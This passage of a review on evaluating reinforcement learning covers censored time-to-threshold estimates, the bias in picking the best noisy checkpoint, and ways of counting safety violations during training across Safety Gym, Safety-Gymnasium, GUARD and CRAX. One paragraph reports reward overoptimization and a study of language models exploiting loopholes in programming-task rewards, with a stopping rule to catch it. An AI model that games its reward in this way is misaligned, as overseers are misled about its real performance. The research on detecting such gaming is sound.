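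The expected time to threshold is the area under the whole survival curve. A's curve is unknown beyond 1,000 episodes, so the area up to the cap has to do. Statisticians call this the restricted mean. With $L$ as the point where the area ends,

$$\text{restricted mean} = \int_0^{L} \hat S(t)\,dt$$

For A, with $L = 1{,}000$, the area is

$$200 \times 1 + 50 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.6 + 700 \times 0.4 = 550$$

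The restricted mean is also 550, because it always equals the mean with the cap entered for censored runs when those runs all stop at the same cap. "Restricted mean" is the correct name for this number. Runs of method A spend an average of 550 of their first 1,000 episodes below the threshold, whether the failed runs were slow or had collapsed.

The estimator becomes useful when runs stop at different times. Suppose a computer crash had ended A's fourth run after 225 episodes. Treating that run as a success at episode 225 would give a mean of 395, and leaving it out would give 438. Kaplan–Meier counts the run until episode 225 and then divides its weight equally among the three runs still going, which gives a restricted mean of 453.

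This division of weight assumes that when a run is stopped is unrelated to how long it would have taken. A random crash satisfies this assumption. If the researcher had instead stopped the run at episode 225 because its curve looked hopeless, Kaplan–Meier would still treat its prospects as equal to those of the other three. The estimate of 453 would then be too low, since the full data, in which this run fails, give 550.

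*From Multi-site Kaplan-Meier Curves to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) builds this kind of violation into simulated medical trials by linking the time a patient leaves the data to the hidden time of the event. A similar violation occurs when a clinical study stops following patients once they receive a treatment that doctors chose based on their prognosis. In reinforcement learning, it occurs when a researcher kills bad runs early to save computing time.

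A common cap for all runs avoids the problem. So does drawing stopping times at random, regardless of how each run is going, as Krüger and colleagues did. The solver had needed at most 95 minutes for the original problems but took more than ten days for some modified ones, so they gave each attempt 5,000 seconds plus a random extra time averaging 12 hours.

### Timeouts and hard failures in robot tests

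*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) applies these methods to real robots and handles slow and hopeless attempts separately. It times trained policies as they carry out a task, so it measures how fast they work, not how fast they learned. The policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and *PhAIL* records a time for each placement.

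If the episode ends while the robot is still trying, the attempt is censored, since the robot might have succeeded with more time. If the robot drops an item where it can't recover it, or the operator has to trigger a safety stop, the attempt counts as a hard failure with an infinite time. If dropped items had been treated as censored, Kaplan–Meier would have divided their weight among the attempts still under way, as if the robot might yet have placed them, and made policies that drop items look better than they are. For the restricted mean, Arkhangelskiy measures the area under the survival curve only up to 240 seconds, so a hard failure counts as 240 seconds.

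| | OpenPI | GR00T | ACT | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted mean, in seconds (lower is better) | 77.7 | 77.2 | 100.9 | 165.8 |
| Speed relative to a human operator, averaged over objects | 13.8% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| Chance of finishing a placement before the human | 10.0% | 9.5% | 13.4% | 2.7% |

The human operator, who controlled the same robot arm remotely, had a restricted mean of 10.5 seconds. Each row of the table has a different winner. The differences between OpenPI and GR00T are negligible, and none of the statistical tests separated them. ACT's rank changes because it has more very fast placements than the other policies but does worse over the full 240 seconds, so its curve crosses theirs. When two curves cross, any single number gives more weight to one part of them. Arkhangelskiy recommends speed relative to a human operator as the default headline number, but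 warns that any single number discards information unless the curve appears with it.

The independence assumption is slightly doubtful here. A robot that is slow with the first items in an episode has less time left for the last one, so its final attempt tends to be censored sooner. Arkhangelskiy accounts for similarity within episodes when calculating the uncertainty, but that doesn't remove any bias in the curve. The results also come from one robot and one kind of task, with about 35 episodes per policy and object.

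The same separation would be useful for training runs, but it is harder to apply because a collapsed run often looks just like a slow one, whereas a battery that has fallen off the table is easy to spot.

### What three reinforcement learning papers did

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), which introduced ARS, is an example of older practice. ARS tries random changes to a very simple policy and moves in the directions that raise the reward. The paper's main table gives the average number of episodes each method needed to reach a reward threshold over three seeds, with "N/A" for methods that did not reach it and "UNK" for unknown results. For example, the basic version of ARS has an N/A for a simulated humanoid, and TRPO, an older method, has one for a swimming robot.

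The table helpfully separates failures from missing results, but it has only one entry per method for each task, so it doesn't show whether one of the three seeds failed. Three seeds are also too few to reveal an unreliable method. One that fails on 40% of seeds, as A did, still has a 22% chance of succeeding on all three. For each version and task, the paper also chose the hyperparameters that gave the lowest average on those same three seeds. If a search like this ignored failed runs, it would choose settings like A over settings like B. The researchers knew that three seeds was a small number but used it to match earlier papers, and they later tested ARS on 100 seeds.

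Luo reports both success counts and restricted means. One experiment compares Disco103, a machine-discovered learning rule, with DQN agents that differ in how much old experience they keep in memory. The agents play Catch, a small game in which they move a paddle to catch a falling ball. Halfway through training, the actions swap effects, and Luo measures how many more steps each agent needs to reach a score of 0.8 or 0.9, where 1 is perfect play. Runs that don't recover are censored after 87,000 steps.

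| Agent (18 seeds each) | Reached 0.8 | Restricted mean | Reached 0.9 | Restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, memory emptied at the swap | 18 | 9,600 | 18 | 12,100 |
| DQN, memory of 28,672 steps | 18 | 31,200 | 18 | 32,700 |
| Disco103 | 18 | 46,300 | 17 | 60,900 |
| DQN, memory of 100,000 steps | 1 | 87,000 | 0 | 87,000 |

The last row shows why the counts are necessary. DQN with the large memory succeeded once, but this happened within about the last 1,000 steps, so its restricted mean is the same as if it had never succeeded. That mean, 87,000, is only the length of the observation period, so it would be wrong to conclude that this agent takes about twice as long as Disco103.

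In a second experiment, the reward moved to a different place. DQN with an emptied memory then reached the 0.8 threshold on 14 seeds but the 0.9 threshold on only 6, with restricted means of 62,800 and 78,200 steps. These figures imply that the successful runs alone averaged about 56,000 and 61,000 steps. A table that left out the failed runs would have shown this small slowdown but not the eight additional failures.

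In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) train simulated walking robots and count falls instead of training steps until a robot's average reward crosses a threshold and stays there for a full averaging window. They repeat this for seven thresholds per robot, with ten seeds per method. For each threshold, they plot the average number of falls among the successful seeds, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters, and print the number of successful seeds beside it. They use a hollow marker if some seeds failed. They also report a separate lower bound that covers all ten seeds, including the failed ones.

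Reporting the number of successful seeds beside their average is a careful way to drop failures, because readers can see how many were dropped. It also shows where the new method, SafeExplorer, does worse. At the lowest threshold for one robot, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded on all ten seeds with one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded on nine with eight falls. On a harder four-legged robot, SafeExplorer reached the main threshold on every seed and none of the five baselines reached it on any, so the baselines have no average there. Averages are still hard to compare when the success counts differ, since one method's average may cover all its seeds and another's only its best three.

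A Kaplan–Meier curve over falls would not solve this, because it assumes that the number of falls at which a run is censored is independent of the number it would need to succeed. Daneshmand and colleagues stop all runs on a given robot after the same number of steps, but by then a clumsy agent has fallen far more often than a careful one. How quickly an agent falls therefore affects both numbers, which breaks the assumption even though every run has the same step cap. The lower bound doesn't need this assumption, because a failed run that has already fallen 900 times will need at least 900 falls to succeed, whatever caused them.

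## Which policy is scored when training stops?

A stopping criterion determines when a run ends, but the researcher still has to decide which of the run's many policies to score. The last policy isn't always the best, because performance can fall during training. An agent learns from data that its own policy collects, so one bad update can lead to worse data and then to more bad updates.

### Four scores from one run

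Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers often leave the choice of policy to their software. Stable Baselines3, a common library, returns the last policy by default. Two others, Sample Factory and RL Games, keep the policy with the best recent training results. The table shows four common rules.

| Rule | What the researcher scores |
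|---|---|
| Last policy | $\pi_K$ |
| Best by training data | the $\pi_k$ with the largest $\bar G_k$ |
| Best by validation | the $\pi_k$ with the largest $\bar V_k$ |
| Final average | $\frac{1}{n}\,(m_{K-n+1} + \dots + m_K)$ |

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy at checkpoint $k$, $m_k$ is its score, and $K$ is the last checkpoint. $\bar G_k$ is the average return over the most recent training episodes, and $\bar V_k$ is the average return over separate episodes used only to test $\pi_k$.

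Using training data requires no extra episodes, but exploration and older policies affect the data. Validation avoids both problems but requires more episodes. The average over the final checkpoints is the expected score of a checkpoint picked at random from the end of the run, not the score of any one policy. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, averages the last five checkpoints of each learned policy. This prevents picking a lucky checkpoint, but it can understate the performance of a method whose best policy could have been saved and used.

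In the invented example, the rule can decide the winner. Suppose one run of each method has these true scores, and B's run gets worse at the end:

| Episodes | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 80 | 84 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Method B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 80 | 88 | 92 | 90 | 70 |

Method A beats method B by 85 to 70 when the last policy is scored, but loses by 85 to 92 when the best policy is scored. Their averages over the last five checkpoints are almost equal, at 85 for A and 84 for B.

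### How far the last policy falls short

Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how much the choice matters in practice by training PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. They ran each policy from 500 fixed starting states and treated its average return $f$ as its true performance. They then defined three measures, each between 0 and 1.

Degradation is how far the last policy has fallen from the best one so far, relative to the run's average:

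$$\text{degradation} = \frac{f_{\text{best}} - f_{\text{last}}}{f_{\text{best}} - \min(f_{\text{last}},\, f_{\text{mean}})}$$

Degradation is 0 if the last policy is the best and 1 if the last policy's score equals the average. B's run above has a mean of 63.5, so its degradation is (92 − 70) / (92 − 63.5) ≈ 0.77.

Accuracy is how much of the best performance a selection rule captures, measured from the worst policy in the run:

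$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{f_{\text{selected}} - f_{\text{min}}}{f_{\text{best}} - f_{\text{min}}}$$

Taking B's last policy gives (70 − 20) / (92 − 20) ≈ 0.69. For the validation rule, Echevarrieta and colleagues also count policies the agent would have reached if it had spent the validation time training, so choosing a better policy has to make up for the lost training time.

Efficiency is the share of the run that the agent needed to first reach the selected policy's return. B's last policy scores 70, which B first reached after 500 of its 1,000 episodes, so choosing that policy gives an efficiency of 0.5. Choosing B's best policy gives 0.8.

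The next table shows how often one rule picked a better policy than another, excluding ties. Degradation is low below 0.25 and high at 0.75 or more.

| Comparison | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last policy | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation beats training data | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training data beats last policy | 44% | 61% | 80% |

Much of the apparent support for validation in the first row follows from the definition of high degradation. The last policy in those cases is far below the best one, so almost any sensible choice will beat it. The 66% is more informative because it comes from cases where the last policy was still close to the best.

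A win can also be very small. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided each run into early, middle and late stages, which gives 21 combinations of task and stage. The last policy's median accuracy was at least 0.75 in 20 of them. The win rates also compare the rules after the same amount of training, so unlike the accuracy measure, they don't account for the resources validation uses. Validation is therefore best seen as protection against runs that end badly, since it often gains little otherwise.

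Training data was a much weaker guide. When degradation was low, the policy it selected was worse than the last policy more often than it was better. Two other papers try to make better use of training data. *For SALE* (2023) freezes the policy for a few training episodes and judges it by its worst return instead of its average, which favours consistent policies. The agent then learns from those episodes, so the test adds nothing to the training budget. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks checkpoints by their average reward on only the hardest recent training problems, for example the 3% on which the model was most uncertain.

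Long budgets looked wasteful on Hopper, the one-legged robot. Its return levelled off after about 31% of the run on average, so a rule could pick an excellent policy and still have low efficiency because the agent had reached that return long before. Some of this apparent waste comes from the experiment itself, because Echevarrieta and colleagues trained every agent for 1.5 times its usual budget to see where the curves would flatten, and 31% of the longer run is 47% of the usual one. The levelling-off point also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so cutting the budget to the average would end some runs too early.

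All these results come from PPO. Echevarrieta and colleagues expect similar results wherever degradation is similar, but they have not tested this on other algorithms. Off-policy methods reuse experience, so they may produce more policies per step, and a fixed validation budget would cover a smaller share of those policies.

### The best of several noisy scores

Picking the checkpoint with the best score is reasonable, but reporting that same score as its performance is a mistake because the score is probably too high. Each additional test is another chance for a checkpoint to score well by luck, which is also why frequent testing leads to more false threshold crossings.

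Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%, and the researcher tests each on ten episodes. A single checkpoint succeeds in all ten with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$. The probability that at least one of the ten checkpoints gets a perfect score is

$$1 - (1 - 0.107)^{10} \approx 0.68$$

The best of the ten scores averages about 97%. If the researcher compares it with a single test of a rival's last policy, which also has a true success rate of 80%, the first method will seem about 17 points better on average, although the two are equally good. With 100 episodes per checkpoint, the best score averages about 86%, which is still about 6 points too high.

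How much of a high score is real depends on how much the checkpoints truly differ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a formula for imperfect reward signals that also fits this case. If true scores and measurement errors are independent, both follow bell curves, and the errors average zero, then

$$\text{expected true score} = \mu + (\text{measured score} - \mu)\,\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

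where $\mu$ is the average score of all checkpoints and $V$ stands for variance. If true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and errors one of 4, the fraction is 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36. A checkpoint that measures 10 points above average is then only 3.6 points above average in truth.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns against comparing one method's maximum score during training with another's score at the end, and gives the Atari methods CURL and SUNRISE as examples. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) scored the same 24 language-model training setups under several rules. Scoring peak checkpoints instead of checkpoints at a fixed common budget raised the baselines by 1.98 points on average and the paper's own methods by 1.71. The main leads survived, but several comparisons with margins of less than a point reversed. The paper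 notes that most work in its area doesn't state which rule it used.

The remedy is to choose the policy using one set of episodes and report its score on another. Patterson and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for hyperparameters, in which the researcher chooses the settings and then runs the experiment again. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language models to work in a computer terminal, selects the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and tests it on a separate benchmark. The same rule applies to every method, so a baseline that deteriorates late in training can still be scored on its best earlier policy.

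Episodes used to choose which policy to keep belong in the training budget, because the choice depends on them. Episodes that only measure the chosen policy can stay outside it, since the policy would be the same without them. In the invented example, testing ten checkpoints on 20 episodes each adds 200 episodes to a run of 1,000. If the total has to stay at 1,000 and the ratio of training to testing is unchanged, only about 833 episodes remain for training. B's slowest run would then stop before reaching a score of 90, which takes it about 950 training episodes.

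Echevarrieta and colleagues tested each policy on only five episodes and adjusted the frequency of tests so that validation took about 20% as much computation as learning. They chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the same runs used for the comparison. This gives validation a small advantage over the last-policy rule, which has nothing to tune.

### Choosing a safe checkpoint

In safe reinforcement learning, a natural rule is to take the checkpoint with the highest reward among those whose measured cost is within the limit:

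$$\hat k = \arg\max_k \; m_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat c_k \le d$$

The measured cost $\hat c_k$ is only an estimate, as Vignola and colleagues note, so some unsafe checkpoints will seem safe by chance. If riskier behaviour also earns more reward, the rule will tend to pick those checkpoints.

Suppose a run has six checkpoints with method B's low violation rate and four with method A's high rate. As before, the limit is 0.15 violations per episode, and no episode has more than one violation.

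| | Careful checkpoints | Reckless checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 6 | 4 |
| Score | 80 | 90 |
| True violations per episode | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that one passes a test of 10 episodes | 74% | 38% |
| Chance that one passes a test of 100 episodes | 96% | 13% |

If the researcher tests each checkpoint on ten episodes, at least one reckless checkpoint passes with probability $1 - (1 - 0.376)^4 \approx 0.85$. Any reckless checkpoint that passes has a higher score than every careful one, so the rule chooses an unsafe policy about 85% of the time, although most of the checkpoints are safe. The measured violation rate of the chosen reckless policy averages about 0.07, roughly a third of its true rate.

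A second test on fresh episodes exposes most of these errors. With 1,000 new episodes, a reckless policy passes less than once in 10,000 tries. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten episodes per test to choose one checkpoint for each seed, then evaluates that checkpoint on 1,000 new episodes, for a total of 10,000 evaluation episodes per method over ten seeds.

The researcher should also decide in advance what to do if the chosen checkpoint fails. The simplest option is to report the failure. Moving on to the next-best checkpoint is also reasonable, but every further test gives another unsafe policy a chance to pass by luck. Always testing the last policy, as Tomilin and colleagues do on CRAX, avoids this selection problem, although that policy may be poor. In all three cases, the test covers only the finished policy, not violations during training.

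### When the reward is imperfect

When the reward only approximates what the researcher wants, more training can raise the measured reward while the real result gets worse. Gao and colleagues showed this in 2022 by training language models against a small reward model and checking them with a larger one that stood in for human judgement. The score from the larger model rose at first and then fell. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern when a weaker AI judge graded answers to medical questions during training. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. Their remedy was to hide a random half of the grading criteria at each step. This barely changed the peak (31.5%) but raised the average over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1%, so the measured benefit depends on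 the checkpoint and is mostly seen when training continues past the peak.

A fixed stopping step is unlikely to suit every run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 runs on programming tasks and found that the step at which half of the model's answers exploited loopholes varied between training recipes and even between repeats of the same recipe. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose tracking a separate evaluation, stopping after its score falls twice in a row, and keeping the best checkpoint. In their simulations, this rule caught 99% of the runs that went wrong and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones, compared with 64.5% of healthy runs when every run stopped at a fixed point. They built the simulated bad runs to peak and then decline, so real runs may be harder to judge. The saved checkpoint also needs a fresh test, because it was chosen for having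 the best of several noisy scores.

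## How are safety violations during training counted, and how does the stopping point change the count?

A finished policy can pass every safety test even if the agent crashed thousands of times while learning it. To count those crashes, a researcher has to decide what counts as one violation, which runs and episodes to include, and what to divide the total by. The stopping criterion affects all the results because it determines how many episodes are counted.

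### Seven measures

Suppose a run has $N$ episodes and $M$ steps in total. Let $c_t$ be the cost of step $t$, $C_n$ the total cost of episode $n$, $V_n$ the number of unsafe events in that episode, and $d$ the cost limit per episode. If every unsafe event has a cost of 1, $V_n$ and $C_n$ are equal.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Final cost, compared with $d$ | $\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} C_e$, over $E$ test episodes of the last policy |
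| Total violations | $\sum_{n=1}^{N} V_n$ |
| Cost rate per step | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} c_t$ |
| Share of violating episodes | the number of episodes with $C_n > d$, divided by $N$ |
| Average excess over the limit | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max(0,\, C_n - d)$ |
| Violations before the threshold | $\sum_{n=1}^{T_\tau} V_n$, with $T_\tau$ in episodes |
| Violations per successful run | the violations in all runs, divided by the number of successful runs |

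*SafeDreamer* writes out the formulas for final cost and cost rate, which it takes from Ray, Achiam and Amodei's work on Safety Gym.

A short example run shows how the first five measures depend on the stopping point. Suppose every episode has 1,000 steps, each unsafe event adds 1 to the episode's cost, and the cost limit is 25. The first five episodes have costs of 60, 35, 15, 10 and 5, and the next five have a cost of 5 each. The latest episode's cost substitutes for a proper test of the last policy.

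| Run stopped after | 2 episodes | 5 episodes | 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| Total violations | 95 | 125 | 150 |
| Cost rate per step | 0.0475 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Share of violating episodes | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Average excess | 22.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

The total number of violations never falls as a run continues, so comparing totals makes shorter runs look safer. The rates and averages have the opposite bias here, because they fall as safe episodes late in the run dilute the dangerous ones at the start. The total excess is 45 at all three stopping points, but dividing it by the number of episodes makes the harm appear to shrink as the run gets longer.

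Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate to total cost partly because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They add that these comparisons are imperfect when the lengths differ greatly, because a much longer run could "average away" the harm done early on.

The dangerous early period can take up a large part of a run. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) trained several methods for 5 million steps with a limit of 25. The paper's own method, CERL, stayed within the limit throughout. CPO, an older method that tries to respect the limit at every update, and LAMBDA, the model-based method, took about 1.5 million steps to satisfy it, almost a third of the run. A researcher who stopped at 1 million steps would have called CPO and LAMBDA unsafe, and one who looked only at the end of the run would have missed the time they spent over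 the limit.

### Harm that averages out

Averages can hide harm even when every run has the same length. With a cost limit of 25, two episodes with costs of 0 and 50 average exactly 25, so they seem to satisfy the limit. But the second episode exceeds it by 25, and the safe first episode doesn't undo that harm.

Whether variation in cost breaks the constraint depends on where the variation comes from. If a single policy has a cost of 0 half the time and 50 the other half, its expected cost is 25, which satisfies a limit of 25 on expected cost. If the agent instead switched from a policy with an expected cost of 0 to one with an expected cost of 50, the second policy was unsafe.

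Theorists have studied this second case. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations over $N$ episodes. For a single cost, they are

$$\text{strong regret} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max(0,\; J_c(\pi_n) - d), \qquad \text{weak regret} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( J_c(\pi_n) - d \right)$$

where $J_c(\pi_n)$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $n$. Weak regret allows what they call "error cancellations", because a very safe policy contributes a negative number that offsets an earlier violation. Suppose an agent alternates between policies with expected costs of 50 and 0. After 1,000 episodes, its weak regret is zero and its strong regret is 12,500.

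Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. For the two that plan with linear programming, they proved that strong regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic and task-dependent factors. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the total excess is ten times as large, so the bound on the average excess per episode falls to a tenth. For the other two, which are Lagrangian and need less computation, they could bound only weak regret.

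A Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty on cost that rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. This can cause oscillations, because a series of safe policies lowers the penalty and makes risky behaviour attractive again. The weak guarantee therefore reflects a real problem, which is important because many practical algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, work this way.

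*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) presents the first computationally efficient algorithm of this type with a guarantee on strong regret. The algorithm adds terms to the objective that damp the oscillations, so that the current policy approaches the best safe one. Without these terms, only the average over all the policies so far is guaranteed to approach it. In experiments on simple tasks, strong regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes when the terms were included, but not when they were left out.

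The guarantee still permits violations. Strong regret can keep growing as long as the average per episode shrinks towards zero, and much of the harm may come at the start. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states and actions, where at least one policy satisfies the limit by some margin. It also requires the researcher to fix the number of episodes in advance, because the algorithm's maximum penalty depends on it. If training stops much earlier or later than planned, that maximum will have been chosen for a different number of episodes.

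Ray and colleagues count every cost the agent incurs. They considered counting only the excess over the limit but rejected this because, they argue, equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. They acknowledge that a run with large oscillations can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady run is clearly preferable.

Whether to count the total cost or only the cost above the limit depends on what the limit means. If each unit of cost is a collision with a person, 20 collisions in an episode are harmful even with a limit of 25, so the total is the right measure. If the cost is the number of seconds a motor runs hot, and the motor tolerates 25 seconds without damage, only the excess matters. A researcher can easily report both measures because they come from the same record of costs.

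None of these totals distinguishes many brief violations from a few long ones. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths through a task with a forbidden zone. The paths have similar total costs, but one has eight unsafe steps in a row and the other at most three. Eckel et al. argue that the longer stretch is more harmful and also teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies.

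Their measure divides the longest unbroken unsafe stretch in each episode by the episode's length, takes the largest of these values in each batch of experience, and averages over batches. If 10% of episodes contain a long unsafe stretch, a batch of one episode has a 10% chance of including at least one such episode, and a batch of ten has a 65% chance. In their experiments, the on-policy methods collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch and the off-policy methods collected one, so the on-policy methods could score worse even if their individual episodes were equally safe.

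Eckel and colleagues calculate the measure separately for each third of training, so that safe behaviour later in the run can't improve the score for the first third. This is a good remedy for dilution, but the score still depends on the training budget. The first third of a 1-million-step run covers about 333,000 steps, while that of a 10-million-step run covers ten times as many. A fixed window, such as the first 300,000 steps, would avoid this dependence.

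### Who is safer in the invented example?

In the invented example, A has 0.2 violations per episode and B has 0.1. Four reasonable ways of counting give these averages:

| What the researcher counts | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations before the threshold, in successful runs only | 50 | 70 |
| Violations per run, if each run stops at the threshold or the cap | 110 | 70 |
| Violations per run, if every run lasts 1,000 episodes | 200 | 100 |
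| Violations per successful run, with stopping at the threshold or the cap | 183 | 70 |

A looks safer in the first row and B in the other three. Since A's violation rate is twice B's, A has a lower violation count only if the researcher counts fewer than half as many episodes for A as for B.

A's successful runs take 250 episodes on average and B's take 700. A has twice as many violations per episode as B (0.2 against 0.1), but its runs are only 36% as long, so it averages fewer violations per successful run (0.2 × 250 = 50, against 0.1 × 700 = 70).

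Including A's two failed runs raises its average to 550 episodes, which is 79% of B's 700, so the order reverses. Each failed run lasts 1,000 episodes and has 200 violations. Excluding both therefore leaves out 400 of A's 550 violations over all five runs, or almost three quarters.

When every run lasts 1,000 episodes, learning speed no longer affects the totals, which differ only because the violation rates differ. A's total rises from 110 to 200 because its three fast runs continue for another 700 to 800 episodes after reaching the threshold. Those extra violations come from the experimental design, since someone who wanted only a successful agent would have stopped earlier.

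The last row divides the total number of violations by the number of successful agents. A had 550 violations and three successful agents, or about 183 violations per success, while B had 350 violations and five successful agents, or 70 per success. This figure is the most useful one for someone who will restart failed runs until one succeeds.

With a shorter cap, A produces a trained agent in fewer episodes than B, but B is still safer. Giving up on each of A's runs after 300 episodes reduces its average with restarts to 450 episodes, compared with 700 for B. A's five runs then last 1,350 episodes in total and have 270 violations, or 90 per successful agent, compared with 70 for B.

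A count that stops at the threshold leaves out any violations after deployment, and these may reverse even the result in the first row. The agents' violation rates don't change after training, so a successful A agent averages 50 violations from training plus 0.2 per episode of use, while a successful B agent averages 70 plus 0.1 per episode. Both reach 90 after 200 episodes of use, and A has more from then on.

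Real violation rates usually change during training. If an agent becomes much safer by the time it reaches the threshold, continuing to a fixed budget adds fewer violations than it does here. If the runs that fail to reach the threshold also have the highest violation rates, dropping them leaves even more violations out of the count.

### What the benchmarks report

Ray and colleagues proposed an early standard for counting harm during training in their work on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. Some earlier papers had compared cost curves by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes. Others had counted every time an agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues endorsed counting and said the count should cover all the agent's experience, not only separate test episodes.

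In the experiments, two simple robots were trained for 10 million steps and a four-legged one for 100 million, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and three seeds. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so a cost rate of 0.025 per step (25 / 1,000) means the average training episode was exactly at the limit. The next table shows results averaged over 18 tasks and scaled so that PPO, which ignores safety, equals 1. TRPO is an older method related to PPO.

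| Method | Final return | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

By the end of training, the two Lagrangian methods had reduced the excess to about 2 or 3% of PPO's, but their cost rates were still about a quarter of PPO's. Much of that remaining cost may be acceptable by the benchmark's own standard, because the cost rate includes costs within the limit. The ranking of the two methods also depends on the measure. TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return and a smaller final excess, while PPO-Lagrangian has a slightly lower cost rate, although a gap this small means little with three seeds.

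Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that satisfies it. Between two safe agents, one dominates if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. They apply this rule only to agents trained for the same number of steps, so that a longer run can't rank higher just by averaging its early violations over more steps. They also note that standard model-free methods without stored experience must keep having accidents to learn from them. For such methods, a larger budget means more harm, even late in training.

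*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. Its tables give each method's final reward relative to PPO's and its final cost as a multiple of the limit, so 1.75 means a cost of about 44 when the limit is 25. For training, the paper sorts episode costs into categories from strongly unsafe to strongly safe.

This shows differences that would be lost in an average. PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training both far above and far below the cost limit than CPO did. A version of the Lagrangian method with a controller that damps oscillations was strongly unsafe less often. The shares still depend on the length of the run, because a long safe period at the end lowers the share of dangerous episodes.

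*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports final reward, final cost and cost rate, all relative to TRPO. It set a target cost of zero for every safe method, which the CPO-based and Lagrangian methods rarely achieved. Relative costs can be misleading when tasks change. When one task's static hazards were replaced with ones that chased the robot, most methods looked safer relative to TRPO. But TRPO's own cost had risen considerably, so a method's relative cost could fall even if it had more accidents than before.

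GUARD also includes methods that train without any safety constraint for the first third of the run to collect data on what is dangerous. Suppose TRPO's costs are constant throughout training, and one of these methods has no accidents after the first third. That method's final cost would be zero, but its cost rate over the whole run would be about a third of TRPO's. A longer training budget wouldn't lower that rate, because the unconstrained phase grows in proportion to the run.

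The main differences among the benchmarks, including the more recent CRAX, are as follows:

| Benchmark | After training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Return, and cost against a limit of 25 | Cost rate over the whole run |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Reward relative to PPO, and cost relative to the limit | Shares of costs from strongly unsafe to strongly safe |
| GUARD | Reward and cost relative to TRPO, with a target cost of zero | Cost rate relative to TRPO |
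| CRAX | Reward, and cost against a limit of 25 | Average excess relative to the limit, for four methods on the easiest level |

### CRAX: the most successful method did the most harm

CRAX has the largest training budget of the four benchmarks, with 500 million steps for each of ten seeds. Tomilin and colleagues compared eight methods on its 24 combinations of task and difficulty. A method wins a combination if its final policy is safe and has the highest reward of all the safe final policies.

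An appendix on behaviour during training also covers four of the methods. PPO-Lagrangian uses the adjustable penalty described above, and PPO-PID adds a controller to stop the penalty from overshooting. P3O raises its penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit and lowers it otherwise. FOCOPS limits how much each update can change the policy while keeping the expected cost within bounds.

Tomilin and colleagues measure learning speed by reward efficiency, the area under the reward curve divided by the length of training and by the best final reward on the task:

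$$\text{reward efficiency} = \frac{1}{R_{\text{best}}} \cdot \frac{1}{M} \int_0^{M} R(t)\,dt$$

Here $R(t)$ is the method's return per episode after $t$ steps, and $M$ is again the number of steps in the run. The best final reward, $R_{\text{best}}$, is the highest average reward over the last 10% of training among all methods except PPO, which is excluded because it ignores safety. A method that reaches a good reward early scores close to 1.

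The second formula measures cumulative violation:

$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{d} \cdot \frac{1}{M} \int_0^{M} \max(0,\; C(t) - d)\,dt$$

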